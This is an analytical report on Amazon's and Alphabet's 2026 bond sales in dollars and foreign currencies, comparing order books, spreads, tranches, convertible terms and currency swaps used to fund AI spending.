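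The two judgments are compatible. Amazon found buyers for every note and still paid less than its banks' opening offer. The additional cost was about 1% of its yearly interest bill on the sale. But the company had less room to borrow more. With a final cover ratio of 1.6, the banks could hardly have sold $37 billion of notes, as they had in March, at the same spreads without filling nearly every order.

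### Price, timing or too much supply

The cut in the spread explains why orders fell from $62 billion to $41 billion, since some investors would only buy at a higher yield. It doesn't explain why orders peaked at half their March level. The banks opened at about 1.45 points on the 40-year notes, the same spread as in March. Amazon's older bonds had become more expensive since then, so the opening offer was, if anything, more generous relative to the alternatives.

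Timing probably explains some of this. Fund managers had no warning of the sale, and those waiting for Amazon's results had a reason to stay out. But investors also sold the bonds of other technology companies, which they would have had little reason to do if bad timing were the only problem. They may have concluded that those companies could also issue bonds without warning. Bank of America expected the deal to make the supply of AI debt harder to predict.

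The amount of new debt seems the best explanation for most of the weakness. AI-related bond sales had reached about $335 billion worldwide by the end of that Tuesday, more than twice the level of 2025, according to Bloomberg's data. Bank of America's narrower count was $270 billion. Nvidia and SpaceX had each sold $25 billion of dollar bonds in June. SpaceX's bonds then fell sharply, which surprised some traders. Fund managers who had lost money on them had good reason to be careful with the next large technology bond.

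Investors had also already bought a lot of Amazon's debt. Including the July notes, the company had issued $92 billion of debt in 2026, more than Alphabet, Meta or Oracle. With the notes from November 2025, the total was $107 billion in less than eight months. Many funds limit how much they lend to any one company, however safe it is. Others follow an index, a standard list of bonds with a weight for each borrower. By July, both kinds of fund may already have held about as much Amazon debt as they could or wanted to.

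Alphabet sold the same amount in the same currency on 6 August, and its orders peaked at about $115 billion, nearly twice Amazon's, even though the total supply of AI debt had grown in the intervening month. General fatigue with AI debt is therefore less convincing as the only explanation for Amazon's weaker demand, and the quantity of Amazon's debt and the poor timing of its sale look more important. The comparison is imperfect because Alphabet's banks had seen what happened in July and could adjust their offer.

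### What Amazon told its banks about further borrowing

During the sale, people familiar with it told Bloomberg that the deal completed Amazon's "U.S. dollar funding needs for 2026" and that any further dollar debt that year would be opportunistic. This means Amazon would borrow because the terms were attractive, not because it needed the money.

The statement could help Amazon borrow at a lower yield, because investors ask for more when they expect the same borrower back soon. But Amazon made no binding commitment. Tolomia reported that a company spokesperson told CNBC that Amazon regularly reviewed its operating plan and made financing decisions accordingly.

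Several news reports on Amazon's July statement omitted both the word "dollar" and the exception for opportunistic sales. The Next Web wrote that Amazon did not plan to issue any more debt in 2026, and Tolomia and Investing.com gave similar versions. On 9 September, Amazon sold £4.25 billion of sterling bonds, as Bahceli reported in *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first sterling bond sale*. The sale contradicted the broader claim but was consistent with the narrower statement in the Bloomberg report, which left Amazon free to borrow in other currencies.

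Amazon sold its $13 billion of convertible bonds on 1 December, less than five months after saying that it had met its dollar needs. The convertibles are dollar debt. Reports of the sale mention no ordinary dollar bonds from Amazon in between. Whether Amazon kept its promise about dollar borrowing depends on whether the December sale was opportunistic.

Amazon pays 0.75% a year on the convertible bonds, or $97.5 million, compared with 4.6% on the three-year notes it sold in July. It had last sold convertibles in January 1999 and February 2000, according to a Chinese report, 金融界's *亚马逊拟发行130亿美元可转债，为互联网泡沫以来首次* (2026). Specialist funds buy convertibles for the chance of a gain on the shares, so Amazon didn't have to return to the buyers who had been reluctant in July.

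But the low coupon greatly understates the cost. Holders can swap each $1,000 bond for 2.9306 shares, which is worthwhile once the share price exceeds about $341, or 30% above its level on the day of the sale. To protect existing shareholders, Amazon bought a capped call, a contract with banks that offsets the cost of those swaps up to a share price of about $525. Newsroom America's *Amazon Prices $13 Billion of 0.75% Convertible Senior Notes Due 2030* (2026) put the contract's price at about $1.385 billion.

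After paying for the capped call and the banks' fees, Amazon keeps about $11.6 billion. It pays interest on the full $13 billion and must repay that amount in January 2030 unless holders take shares instead. This makes its effective borrowing cost about 4.6% a year, the same as the coupon on July's three-year notes. If the share price rises above $525, existing shareholders bear a further cost that this figure does not include.

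Ordinary three-year notes would probably have cost Amazon more in December than in July, because yields on similar technology bonds had risen. The convertible bonds may therefore have saved the company about half a percentage point a year, not counting any tax advantage. That reasonable saving fits the word "opportunistic" better than the 0.75% coupon does, because few companies would turn down a slightly cheaper loan from a new group of lenders.

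Amazon's need for money had grown as well. In July investors expected it to spend about $200 billion in 2026, and by December the figure was about $220 billion. Its free cash flow in the 12 months to the end of September was minus $42.4 billion. The statement that the July sale covered the year's dollar needs may have been true when Amazon's bankers passed it on, but it assumed a budget that the company later exceeded. Amazon literally kept to the statement, because the exception for opportunistic sales covered the convertible bonds, but an investor who took it to mean that Amazon would issue no more dollar debt before January would have been wrong.

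Amazon also arranged a loan facility of up to $80 billion, which it disclosed at the end of October. It can draw the money between early 2027 and the third quarter of 2028, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)继续为AI支出输血* (2026), so the facility doesn't add to its 2026 debt or conflict with the July statement. The facility may matter more to holders of the July notes than the convertible bonds do, because its lenders would receive a claim on some of the hardware that Amazon buys with their money and would be paid first from that hardware's value. The convertible bonds are unsecured, like almost all investment-grade notes, so in a bankruptcy their holders would have no better claim than holders of the July notes.

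## Alphabet's $25 billion sale of August 2026

Alphabet sold $25 billion of dollar notes on 6 August 2026, a month after Amazon sold the same amount. Orders peaked at about $115 billion, nearly twice Amazon's peak, but Alphabet still paid a slightly wider final spread on its longest notes, which mature in 40 years. The spread was 1.30 percentage points, compared with 1.25 for Amazon in July and 0.95 for Alphabet in February.

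In late July, Alphabet raised its 2026 capital expenditure forecast to as much as $205 billion and reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public in 2004. Investors sold AI-related debt in the weeks before Alphabet's bond sale. A week before the sale, a bond for one of Meta's data centers drew so little early interest that it priced at its opening spread, which is rare for investment-grade debt, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Reuters' *Alphabet looks to raise up to $25 billion from latest bond sale* (2026) put Alphabet's target at $20 billion to $25 billion, and the company raised the full $25 billion.

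### The ten tranches

Alphabet's lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb list the same notes as *Alphabet $25 billion notes offering* by Davis Polk, the underwriters' lawyers. The starting rates on the floating-rate notes come from *Alphabet leads August issuance race* (2026) in The DESK, a trade publication.

| Due | Amount | Coupon | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 (floating) | $750 million | 4.078% at first | $30.6 million at first |
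| 2028 | $1.25 billion | 4.500% | $56.3 million |
| 2029 (floating) | $500 million | 4.238% at first | $21.2 million at first |
| 2029 | $2 billion | 4.625% | $92.5 million |
| 2031 | $3.5 billion | 4.875% | $170.6 million |
| 2033 | $2.5 billion | 5.200% | $130 million |
| 2036 | $4.5 billion | 5.450% | $245.3 million |
| 2046 | $3 billion | 6.250% | $187.5 million |
| 2056 | $4.5 billion | 6.375% | $286.9 million |
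| 2066 | $2.5 billion | 6.500% | $162.5 million |

Alphabet pays about $1.33 billion a year in interest on the fixed-rate notes, an average rate of 5.6%, compared with 4.8% on the notes it sold in February. Unlike the February sale, the August sale included two-year and floating-rate notes, but the share of notes due in 2046 or later still rose from 36% to 40%.

Alphabet's floating-rate notes due in 2028 initially carried an interest rate 0.42 percentage points lower than its fixed-rate notes due the same year. They will cost Alphabet more overall if the overnight rate averages more than 0.42 points above its August level until they mature. On the day of the sale, traders expected the US Federal Reserve to raise its rate by about 0.33 points by the end of the year, according to Wallstreetcn's *Ignoring AI CapEx Concerns! Alphabet Plans $25 Billion Bond Issuance* (2026). The market therefore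 expected the two kinds of note to cost about the same, and Alphabet's saving depended mostly on rates rising by less than traders expected.

The DESK put the sale at $24.15 billion, but the tranches listed in its article add up to $25 billion. A missing tranche can't explain the $850 million difference, because no tranche or combination of tranches equals that amount. The banks' fees and any discount on the notes would reduce what Alphabet received, but hardly by 3.4% (Amazon's underwriters earned 0.23% in March). The lower total is most likely a data error. The article also mixes up the two sets of notes due in 2028, describing the 4.5% notes as the floating-rate ones.

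### A large order book and a higher price

Shortly before 9 a.m. in New York, MNI listed opening spreads of 0.60 points on the two-year fixed-rate notes and 0.70 points on the three-year fixed-rate notes. Alphabet's three-year notes in February had a final spread of 0.27 points. The 40-year notes opened at 1.55 points.

These opening spreads were up to 0.40 points wider than those on Alphabet's existing bonds, a bigger premium than investment-grade borrowers usually offer. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, said that morning that deals like this needed higher concessions because appetite was softening, and that the sale would test whether the banks could still tighten spreads. The banks then cut the 40-year spread by 0.25 points, the same amount as in February, though in February they had started at 1.20 points. That left a concession of at most about 0.15 points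 on the 40-year notes, which costs Alphabet up to $3.75 million a year on the $2.5 billion tranche.

Alphabet's higher borrowing cost helps explain why orders reached 4.6 times the amount on sale. A cover ratio measures demand only at the terms on offer, and the August terms were much better for investors. If the largest premium was on the 40-year notes, Alphabet's older long bonds were trading at about 1.15 points. If the banks had opened at 1.20 points, as they did in February, the new notes would have paid only 0.05 points more than bonds investors could already buy, and few investors would have hurried to order. At 1.55 points, almost any fund willing to own Alphabet's debt had a reason to bid.

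Even the final spread left room for a quick profit. On a 40-year note, 0.15 points of yield is worth about 2% of the price. A fund that bought at a spread of 1.30 points could gain about that much if the new notes began trading in line with the old ones, and a fund that already owned the old notes could sell them and buy the new ones to earn more income. Much of a large order book may consist of bids like these, which would disappear if the borrower removed the premium.

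Alphabet might have been able to pay somewhat less interest. The size of its final order book isn't known, but when Amazon's banks cut its spread by 0.20 percentage points in July, investors withdrew about a third of their orders. If Alphabet lost the same share, it still had about $77 billion of orders, or three times what it was selling. A further cut of 0.05 percentage points across all the notes would have saved it $12.5 million a year. But Alphabet expected to return to the market within about six months, so it had a reason to keep its buyers satisfied.

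### Treasury yields and Alphabet's own spread

Between February and August, Alphabet's coupons rose by 0.65 to 0.93 percentage points at every maturity it offered in both sales. The 40-year notes give the clearest breakdown of the rise between Treasury yields and Alphabet's spread, because both final spreads are known. In February their coupon was 5.75% and their spread 0.95 points, which implies a 30-year Treasury yield of about 4.80%. In August the coupon was 6.50% and the spread 1.30 points, which implies a Treasury yield of about 5.20%. Of the 0.75-point rise, 0.40 points came from Treasury yields and 0.35 from Alphabet's spread.

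The other rows in this table are partly estimates. The ten-year figures use Wallstreetcn's report of a ten-year Treasury yield of about 4.65% that day, and the 30-year figures use the 5.20% Treasury yield implied by the 40-year notes. The split for the three-year notes assumes that the banks cut the opening spread by 0.25 points, as they did on the longest notes.

| Notes | Coupon in February | Coupon in August | Rise | From Treasury yields | From Alphabet's spread |
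|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-year | 3.700% | 4.625% | 0.93 points | about 0.75 | about 0.18 |
| 10-year | 4.800% | 5.450% | 0.65 points | about 0.48 | about 0.17 |
| 30-year | 5.650% | 6.375% | 0.73 points | about 0.38 | about 0.35 |
| 40-year | 5.750% | 6.500% | 0.75 points | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Coupons only approximate yields, so any of these figures could be off by several hundredths of a point. Even so, higher Treasury yields account for most of the rise on the shorter notes, where the Federal Reserve's expected rate increases matter most, and about half of the rise on the long ones.

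On the seven maturities that appear in both sales, Alphabet is paying about $169 million a year more than it would at February's coupons. If the estimated splits hold for all seven, about $55 million of that, roughly a third, comes from the wider spreads. Alphabet would have paid the rest even if lenders' view of it had not changed since February.

The spread had been stable before that. In November 2025, Alphabet paid 0.62 points over Treasuries on ten-year notes and 0.82 on 30-year notes, according to MNI's list for the day, and in February it paid 0.63 and 0.83. Investors had bought $37.5 billion of its dollar notes in about three months with almost no change in the spread. The spread widened afterwards, as Alphabet and its rivals borrowed more and raised their spending plans. By the morning of 6 August, Alphabet's older 40-year notes were probably trading at about 1.15 points over Treasuries,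 so more than half of the 0.35-point increase had already happened before Alphabet offered a concession on the new notes.

Investors who bought Alphabet's long-term notes in February had lost money by August. The new 30-year notes yielded about 6.4%, so the February notes of similar maturity, which had a 5.65% coupon, were worth only about 90% to 92% of face value. Half a year of interest covered about a third of the loss. An insurer that plans to hold the notes until 2056 can ignore the loss, but a fund that reports its results every quarter can't, so it had good reason to want a better price in the August sale.

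### Amazon's orders and Alphabet's orders

The two summer sales were the same size and had similar maturities, so their terms can be compared. The opening yield is the Treasury yield plus the opening spread.

| | Amazon, 7 July | Alphabet, 6 August |
|---|---|---|
| Amount sought at first | at least $25 billion | $20 billion to $25 billion |
| Peak orders | $62 billion | about $115 billion |
| Cover ratio at the peak | 2.5 | 4.6 |
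| Opening 40-year spread | about 1.45 points | 1.55 points |
| Final 40-year spread | 1.25 points | 1.30 points |
| Concession on the longest notes | about 0.20 points | up to about 0.15 points |
| 30-year Treasury yield | about 5.00% | about 5.20% |
| Opening yield on 40-year notes | about 6.45% | about 6.75% |
| Final 40-year coupon | 6.25% | 6.50% |

Alphabet offered a noticeably higher yield than Amazon, 6.75% against 6.45%, which must have helped attract buyers such as life insurers, which have promised customers fixed payments for decades and care about total return. But two thirds of the difference came from higher Treasury yields, which investors could get without lending to a technology company. Each company's opening offer paid roughly 0.40 points more than its own older bonds. Yield is also an unconvincing explanation for a doubling of orders because Amazon's July sale drew half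 as many orders as its March sale at the same opening spread.

The July sell-off could have increased demand for Alphabet's new bonds by making its debt cheaper, or reduced demand by showing that prices could fall further. The weak response to the Meta data-center bond at the end of July suggests that low prices alone were not enough to attract buyers, although that bond financed a single project and investors may have preferred Alphabet's credit.

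Bond prices had started to recover by the time Alphabet sold its bonds. Treasuries gained in the first days of August, and Brett Kozlowski, a portfolio manager at GW&K Investment Management, told Bloomberg that investors had responded well for several days to corporate bonds and "especially technology". Funds bid more readily when their recent purchases are making money. Alphabet had also published its results two weeks earlier, whereas Amazon had sold its July notes before reporting its results. Alphabet's results were hardly reassuring, but lenders can price bad results more easily once they have seen them.

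Market conditions were less favorable on Thursday, the day of the sale. The Financial Times reported that the Federal Reserve's chair was prepared to raise interest rates in September if inflation came in high, and Treasury yields rose. Investors still placed orders, which suggests that their better mood the week before mattered more than the choice of day.

Amazon had also used up more of its buyers' capacity for its bonds. In the eight months before its July sale, it had sold $52 billion of dollar bonds, mostly in March. Alphabet had sold $37.5 billion of them since November and none since February. By The Next Web's count, Alphabet had sold more than $114 billion of debt since the start of 2025, the most of any AI-related borrower, but a large part of it was in other currencies and went to other investors. A dollar fund that limits its holdings of each borrower therefore probably had more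 room for Alphabet in August than it had for Amazon in July. Alphabet had also raised nearly $85 billion from shareholders in June, which gave its lenders extra protection against losses.

Timing and this smaller stock of recent dollar debt explain the difference in orders better than yield does, but one sale by each company is too few to show how much each factor contributed. Real demand also probably differed less than orders did, because buyers had received only about a fifth of their peak orders in February and so had reason to order more than they wanted in August.

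Alphabet's 40-year spread was about 0.25 points narrower than Amazon's in the spring, but 0.05 points wider by the summer. The July sell-off, which came between the two sales, explains part of that reversal, but Alphabet had clearly lost the large price advantage it had in February. Investors may not have thought Alphabet was the safer company, or they did not pay much for the difference.

### The plan to sell twice a year

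During the sale, Alphabet told investors through its banks that it intended to borrow in the US bond market twice a year. Yicai's *Alphabet巨额债券发行吸引约1150亿美元认购需求* (2026) says the message was probably meant to calm fears of a flood of new technology debt, and Outlook Business' *Alphabet is seeking to raise up to $25 billion* (2026) interprets it similarly. A fund manager who knows that Alphabet sells notes in, say, February and August can keep cash ready and doesn't have to worry that a surprise sale in between will lower the value of the notes they just bought.

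The message also implied that Alphabet was finished with the US market for 2026, since it had already sold notes there in February. This gave funds that wanted new Alphabet notes in dollars some reason to place an order, because they would otherwise have to wait until 2027.

Still, the plan is unlikely to explain much of the gap in orders between Alphabet and Amazon. In July, Amazon's banks had passed on a stronger reassurance that the company had already met its dollar borrowing needs for the year, yet Amazon drew barely half as many orders. Alphabet's message may have been more believable because it described a routine rather than a one-off stop. It may also have affected the price more than the number of orders, by persuading some investors to accept a smaller concession, but no evidence separates that effect from the market's recovery.

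The plan only loosely limits Alphabet's borrowing. It restricts how often the company sells notes, not how much it sells, and its last three dollar sales had grown from $17.5 billion to $20 billion to $25 billion. Two sales a year at the latest size would total $50 billion. The plan is also a statement of intent, with no penalty for abandoning it, and it covers only the US market. Three weeks later, Alphabet sold A$5.5 billion of bonds (Cleary Gottlieb, *Alphabet in Inaugural A$5.5 Billion AUD-Denominated Bonds Offering*, 2026), and in November it sold bonds in euros. Neither sale broke the plan, but both added to the debt that holders of the August notes have to consider.

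### Other bonds that day and the notes' later price

Treasury yields rose by three to four basis points on news of the sale, and long bonds fell most in price, according to Wallstreetcn, which attributed the rise in long yields mainly to the coming supply of Alphabet notes. The sale was not the only cause, because the report about the Federal Reserve raised short-term yields the same day. If yields were still 0.04 percentage points higher when the banks set the coupons, the increase cost Alphabet about $9.5 million a year on its fixed-rate notes.

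A rise of that size in Treasury yields lowers the prices of other hyperscalers' bonds, by about half a percent for a 30-year note. These bonds seem to have lost less value than in July, when Treasury yields also rose and Amazon's announcement widened the bonds' spreads by six to 15 basis points. Reports of Alphabet's sale mention no comparable widening. Spreads had already risen during July, so prices may have had less room to fall, and investors had known for two weeks that Alphabet needed more money.

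The August notes had probably lost some value by the autumn. In early November, Alphabet's older notes due in 2031 yielded about 5.3%. At that yield, August's 4.875% notes, which mature six months after the older ones, would have been worth about 98% of face value. Interest since August would have offset more than half of that loss. Buyers of the longest notes, due in 40 years, were more exposed to rising yields. If the yield on those notes also rose by about 0.4 points, they lost more than 5% of their price in under three months.

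## Sales in euros, sterling, Swiss francs, yen and Canadian dollars

Alphabet borrowed more in foreign currencies than in dollars in 2026. It sold $35.8 billion of foreign-currency notes in the first nine months, according to EconoTimes, and almost $15 billion more in four sales in November. Its dollar notes totaled $45 billion. Amazon raised about $36 billion in foreign currencies and $62 billion from ordinary dollar notes.

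The table lists both companies' foreign-currency sales. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Date | Borrower | Currency | Amount | Orders | Longest maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Alphabet | Sterling | £5.5 billion | £9.5 billion for the 100-year notes alone | 100 years |
| 10 February | Alphabet | Swiss francs | CHF 3.055 billion | – | 25 years |
| 11 March | Amazon | Euros | €14.5 billion | about €28 billion | 38 years |
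| Early May | Alphabet | Euros | €9 billion | – | 37 years |
| Early May | Alphabet | Canadian dollars | C$8.5 billion | – | 30 years |
| 15 May | Alphabet | Yen | ¥576.5 billion | – | 40 years |
| May | Amazon | Swiss francs | CHF 2.82 billion | – | 25 years |
| June | Amazon | Canadian dollars | C$14 billion | – | 30 years |
| Late August | Alphabet | Australian dollars | A$5.5 billion | – | 20 years |
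| 9 September | Amazon | Sterling | £4.25 billion | more than £12 billion | 19 years |
| 2 November | Alphabet | Euros | €6 billion | more than €17 billion | 19 years |
| 12 November | Alphabet | Hong Kong dollars | HK$16 billion | more than HK$32.5 billion | 10 years |
| 12 November | Alphabet | Singapore dollars | S$2.28 billion | more than S$4 billion | 30 years |
| 19 November | Alphabet | Canadian dollars | C$6 billion | – | – |

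The orders for Amazon's euro notes are an estimate: IFR's total for both currencies in March, minus the dollar orders reported on the day.

### New lenders and low coupons

Insurers and pension funds mostly hold bonds in the currency in which they will pay their customers. A Swiss pension fund that buys Alphabet's dollar notes loses money when the dollar falls against the franc, unless it pays to hedge. Notes in francs remove that currency risk and reach investors who may own none of the company's debt. Amazon therefore borrows in one market after another, taking what investors in each will lend at an acceptable spread, according to The Next Web's *Amazon sells its first sterling bonds, taking 2026 borrowing past $92bn* (2026).

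European fund managers had reason to buy the bonds because a technology company with a high credit rating helps them spread their risk. Banks, utilities and older industries make up much of their market, according to Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI* (2026). S&P rates Alphabet AA+ and Amazon AA.

Borrowing in Swiss francs also gives Alphabet a lower coupon, but the saving depends on the exchange rate. Alphabet pays 1.2525% on its Swiss notes due in 2036 and 4.8% on the dollar notes due that year, which it sold in the same week. It must pay the interest and repay the Swiss notes in francs, so if it spends the money in the United States and the franc gains about 3.5% a year against the dollar, the whole saving disappears.

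### Turning euro debt into dollar debt

A currency swap removes this risk. Suppose a company sells €100 million of ten-year notes with a 3.9% coupon when a euro costs $1.15, and it needs dollars. It agrees with a bank to make these exchanges:

| | The company receives | The company pays |
|---|---|---|
| On the first day | $115 million | the €100 million it has raised |
| Each year | €3.9 million, which it passes on to its noteholders | $5.98 million |
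| After ten years | €100 million, with which it repays the notes | $115 million |

The company now has, in effect, a $115 million loan at 5.2%. If the euro has risen to $1.30 when the notes mature, the company still pays $115 million, instead of the $130 million it would owe without the swap.

The bank arrives at 5.2% by replacing euro interest rates with dollar ones. Say the ten-year benchmark rate is 3.0% in euros and 4.2% in dollars. The company's euro coupon then includes a spread of 0.9 points. The bank charges the dollar benchmark, the same 0.9 points and a further 0.1 for the swap. (A real swap also adjusts the spread slightly, because a basis point of euro interest and a basis point of dollar interest aren't worth exactly the same.)

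The company has to compare that 5.2% with the cost of a new dollar bond. If American investors want a spread of 1.1 points, a dollar bond costs 5.3%, and borrowing in euros saves 0.1 points, or $115,000 a year. The swap has removed almost all of the 1.4-point difference between the two coupons. If European investors had also asked for 1.1 points, the euro notes would have cost 5.4% after the swap, and the dollar bond would have been cheaper. The price of the swap can also rise when many American companies want to make the same exchange.

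Morningstar says that technology companies save money by borrowing in euros and swapping into dollars. Yet Sven Wagner, a bond manager at the Swiss firm Swisscanto, says in the same article that Amazon's spreads in Swiss francs were about the same as in euros and "clearly above USD". A borrower that pays a wider spread abroad is unlikely to save money after the swap unless the swap's terms are unusually good. The search for new lenders therefore explains the Swiss sale better than cost does, and the same may be true of the euro sales.

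A company with large foreign businesses can also keep its foreign debt in the original currency. If the euro falls, a European subsidiary of Alphabet is worth fewer dollars, but Alphabet also owes fewer dollars on its euro debt. Accountants call debt used in this way a net investment hedge. Alphabet (2026) reported in its second-quarter filing that $23.8 billion of its foreign-currency debt, about half of the total, was used this way at the end of June. Six months earlier, nearly all of its foreign-currency debt was.

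Alphabet may have swapped the other half into dollars, but its accounts show little evidence of it. The face value of its currency contracts hardly changed in the first half of 2026, while its foreign-currency debt grew by about $30 billion. New swaps may have replaced contracts that expired, or Alphabet may have kept some of the money in the currencies it borrowed. Amazon seems to use its debt in a similar way. In the quarter when it sold its first euro notes, it recorded its first result from net investment hedges, a loss of $85 million (Amazon, 2026).

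### The 100-year sterling bond

Alphabet sold its sterling and Swiss franc notes in February, a day after its dollar notes. Both sales set records in their markets, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Bond Market Eyes Blowout Sales Boosted by Alphabet’s Debut* (2026). The sterling notes had five maturities, listed in Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026). The longest tranche was £1 billion of notes due in 2126 with a 6.125% coupon.

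British pension schemes and life insurers are the main buyers of long sterling bonds. When interest rates fall, a pension scheme needs more money today to cover the pensions it has promised, because its savings will earn less. Long bonds also rise in price when rates fall, which makes up some of the shortfall. Hardly any of the promised pensions will still be payable in 2126, so schemes buy the 100-year notes mainly for their income and their sensitivity to interest rates.

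The next table shows how a one-percentage-point change in yield would affect the prices of three of the sterling notes, assuming each starts at face value.

| | Due 2029 | Due 2058 | Due 2126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon | 4.125% | 5.875% | 6.125% |
| Price change if the yield rises by one point | −2.7% | −12.8% | −14.0% |
| Price change if the yield falls by one point | +2.8% | +16.0% | +19.4% |

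The 100-year notes are only a little more sensitive than the 32-year ones, because money due in the distant future is worth very little now. At a yield of 6.125%, the £1 billion that Alphabet must repay in 2126 is worth about £2.6 million today. Payments after 2058 make up only about 15% of the 100-year notes' value.

By the same arithmetic, a default in the distant future would have little effect on the notes' value today. Nobody can know whether Alphabet will exist in 2090, but if it stopped paying then, the lost payments would be worth about 2% of the notes' face value today. A buyer is much more exposed to how Alphabet does over the next 30 years, and a buyer of the notes due in 2058 takes nearly the same risk. Investors received an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest for lending for another 68 years.

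Bids for the 100-year notes reached £9.5 billion, so the average buyer received about a tenth of its order. Few companies sell bonds this long, so funds seeking them had little else to choose from and probably ordered more than they wanted. The cover ratio of 9.5 is therefore a poor guide to how much more Alphabet could have borrowed for a century.

Alphabet owes £61.25 million a year in fixed interest on the notes. If it makes every payment until 2126, it will have paid £6.1 billion in interest on a £1 billion loan. It may repay the notes early, at prices set out in their terms.

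### Alphabet's sales from May to August

In early May, Alphabet sold euro notes in six tranches and Canadian dollar notes in four. The euro coupons ranged from 3.2% for notes due in 2030 to 4.8% for those due in 2063, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in €9 Billion Offering and Inaugural C$8.5 Billion Offering* (2026). The largest Canadian tranche, at C$2.75 billion, was also the longest, with a 30-year term and a 5% coupon.

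The yen sale followed on 15 May. It raised ¥576.5 billion ($3.6 billion), the most any foreign company has raised in a yen bond sale and more than the ¥430 billion Berkshire Hathaway raised in 2019. Coupons ranged from 1.965% on the three-year notes to 4.599% on the 40-year notes (Quartz, 2026). Zawya reported that Mizuho Securities described strong demand from Japanese and foreign investors, but Mizuho was one of the underwriters and had an interest in presenting the sale favourably.

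Maturities varied widely by currency. The average was 31 years for Alphabet's sterling notes, 15 for its Canadian dollar notes, 13 for its May euro notes, 10 for its Swiss franc notes and 8 for its yen notes. A company that wants long-term debt can therefore raise more of it in sterling than in yen, even if yen coupons are lower.

Australian investors wanted more floating-rate notes. These made up A$2.25 billion, or 41%, of the A$5.5 billion that Alphabet sold in Australia in August, according to Cleary Gottlieb's announcement, compared with 5% of its US dollar sale three weeks earlier. The longest Australian notes, due in 2046, have a 6.9% coupon, the highest known coupon of any Alphabet tranche in 2026.

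### Amazon's four sales

Amazon's €14.5 billion sale in March was the largest corporate bond sale ever in euros. The notes fall due between 2028 and 2064 and include €1.8 billion at a floating rate. Their average maturity is about ten years, compared with almost 17 for the dollar notes Amazon sold the day before. Estimated orders were about 1.9 times the amount on sale, compared with a peak of 3.4 times for the dollar notes. That ratio is modest for a well-known company's first bond sale in a currency, although Amazon was seeking a record sum from a smaller market.

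In May, Amazon sold Swiss franc notes in six tranches. Swissinfo's *Amazon Sells Swiss Franc Bond Offering in Record Six Parts* reported that Amazon increased the size several times as orders came in, while the spreads settled near the middle of the range the banks had first suggested. Amazon evidently preferred a larger loan to a cheaper one. Apostolos Bantis of the Swiss bank UBP said in Swissinfo's *Amazon Prepares to Sell First Swiss Franc Bond in AI Push* (2026) that selling several maturities at once helps keep concessions small.

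In June, Amazon raised C$14 billion from notes maturing in three to 30 years, the largest corporate bond offering in Canada's history, according to Osler's *Amazon in its $14-billion inaugural maple bond offering* (2026). A maple bond is a Canadian-dollar bond that a foreign company sells in Canada.

On 9 September, investors ordered more than £12 billion of Amazon's sterling notes, at least 2.8 times the £4.25 billion it sold. That ratio was slightly higher than the peak of 2.5 for its dollar notes in July, but the sterling sale was less than a quarter as large. The Next Web reported opening spreads over British government bonds of about 0.70 percentage points for the three-year notes, 0.90 for the six-year, 1.05 for the 12-year and 1.10 for the 19-year. The final spreads were 0.53, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.93 points, according to Business Standard's *Amazon to raise over $5 bn in first sterling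 bond sale* (2026).

Robert Schiffman and Suchi Trivedi of Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, called the 19-year tranche a test of whether investors would lend for so long to pay for AI. Amazon passed easily, with buyers charging only 0.03 percentage points more for 19 years than for 12. The chips Amazon is buying will be obsolete long before 2045, but lenders were relying on the whole company for repayment when they priced the notes.

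### Demand after the fall in technology shares

Alphabet's shares fell by almost 19% in October. The company lost about $500 billion in market value on 29 October, the day after it reported results. Kitson described this as Alphabet's largest one-day fall ever. Four days later, Alphabet offered bonds in euros.

Alphabet raised its €6 billion, and orders reached about 2.9 times that amount, but it had to pay wider spreads than in May. 东方财富网's *Alphabet势将通过欧元债券发行筹集60亿欧元 付出更高溢价吸引买家* (2026) reported that the spreads on Alphabet's older euro bonds had widened by as much as 0.6 percentage points since they began trading. That much widening would cut the price of the notes due in 2063 by about 9.5%. Investors who knew this still placed most of their orders for the longest new tranche, so they don't seem to have been afraid to lend to Alphabet for many years. However, the longest maturity on offer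 was 19 years, compared with 37 in May. Alphabet may have been unwilling to fix the autumn's wider spreads for longer.

Ten days later Alphabet sold its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars. According to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026), the banks running the sale accounted for HK$12.78 billion of the first HK$24 billion in orders, and S$790 million of the first S$2.5 billion. Other investors had ordered about HK$11 billion of the Hong Kong dollar bonds by then, more than the HK$8 billion that Alphabet had set as its minimum.

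Orders had passed HK$32.5 billion by the time the banks announced the final price guidance, according to 金融界's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)首次发行港元及新加坡元债券 筹资近40亿美元拓宽AI融资渠道* (2026). Alphabet doubled the Hong Kong dollar sale from its minimum to HK$16 billion and still lowered the yields. The ten-year notes opened at 5.50% and finished at 5.20%, with the final figure reported in EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026). Orders of about twice the amount sold are ordinary, and the banks' own bids probably inflate them, but a borrower in real difficulty could not have doubled the sale while lowering the yields.

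Alphabet priced its second Canadian sale on 19 November. It expected to keep C$5.97 billion of the C$6 billion after the banks' fees, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026). The fees were therefore about 0.5%, roughly twice the rate Amazon paid on its dollar notes in March.

The November sales raised nearly $15 billion in under three weeks, none of it in dollars. Lenders abroad were clearly still willing to finance Alphabet after its shares fell, though the euro sale shows that they wanted a higher return. No single market had to supply more than about $7 billion.

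### The effect on local borrowers

Technology companies' share of Morningstar's index of eurozone corporate bonds rose from 3.97% at the end of 2025 to 4.82% some months into 2026. The share of American companies in all industries rose less, from 19.58% to 20.12%. If American companies sold most of the new technology bonds, the shares of other American borrowers and of European borrowers both fell.

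Index funds have to follow these changes. A €1 billion fund that copies the index would have moved about €8.5 million into technology bonds and held that much less of everything else. If enough funds do the same and no new money arrives, a European utility or carmaker has to offer a higher yield to sell its own bonds. The European Central Bank warned in early September that the hyperscalers could raise other borrowers' costs by crowding them out in this way. De Luca, head of asset management at the investment firm Gamma Capital Markets, had the same concern about further AI debt.

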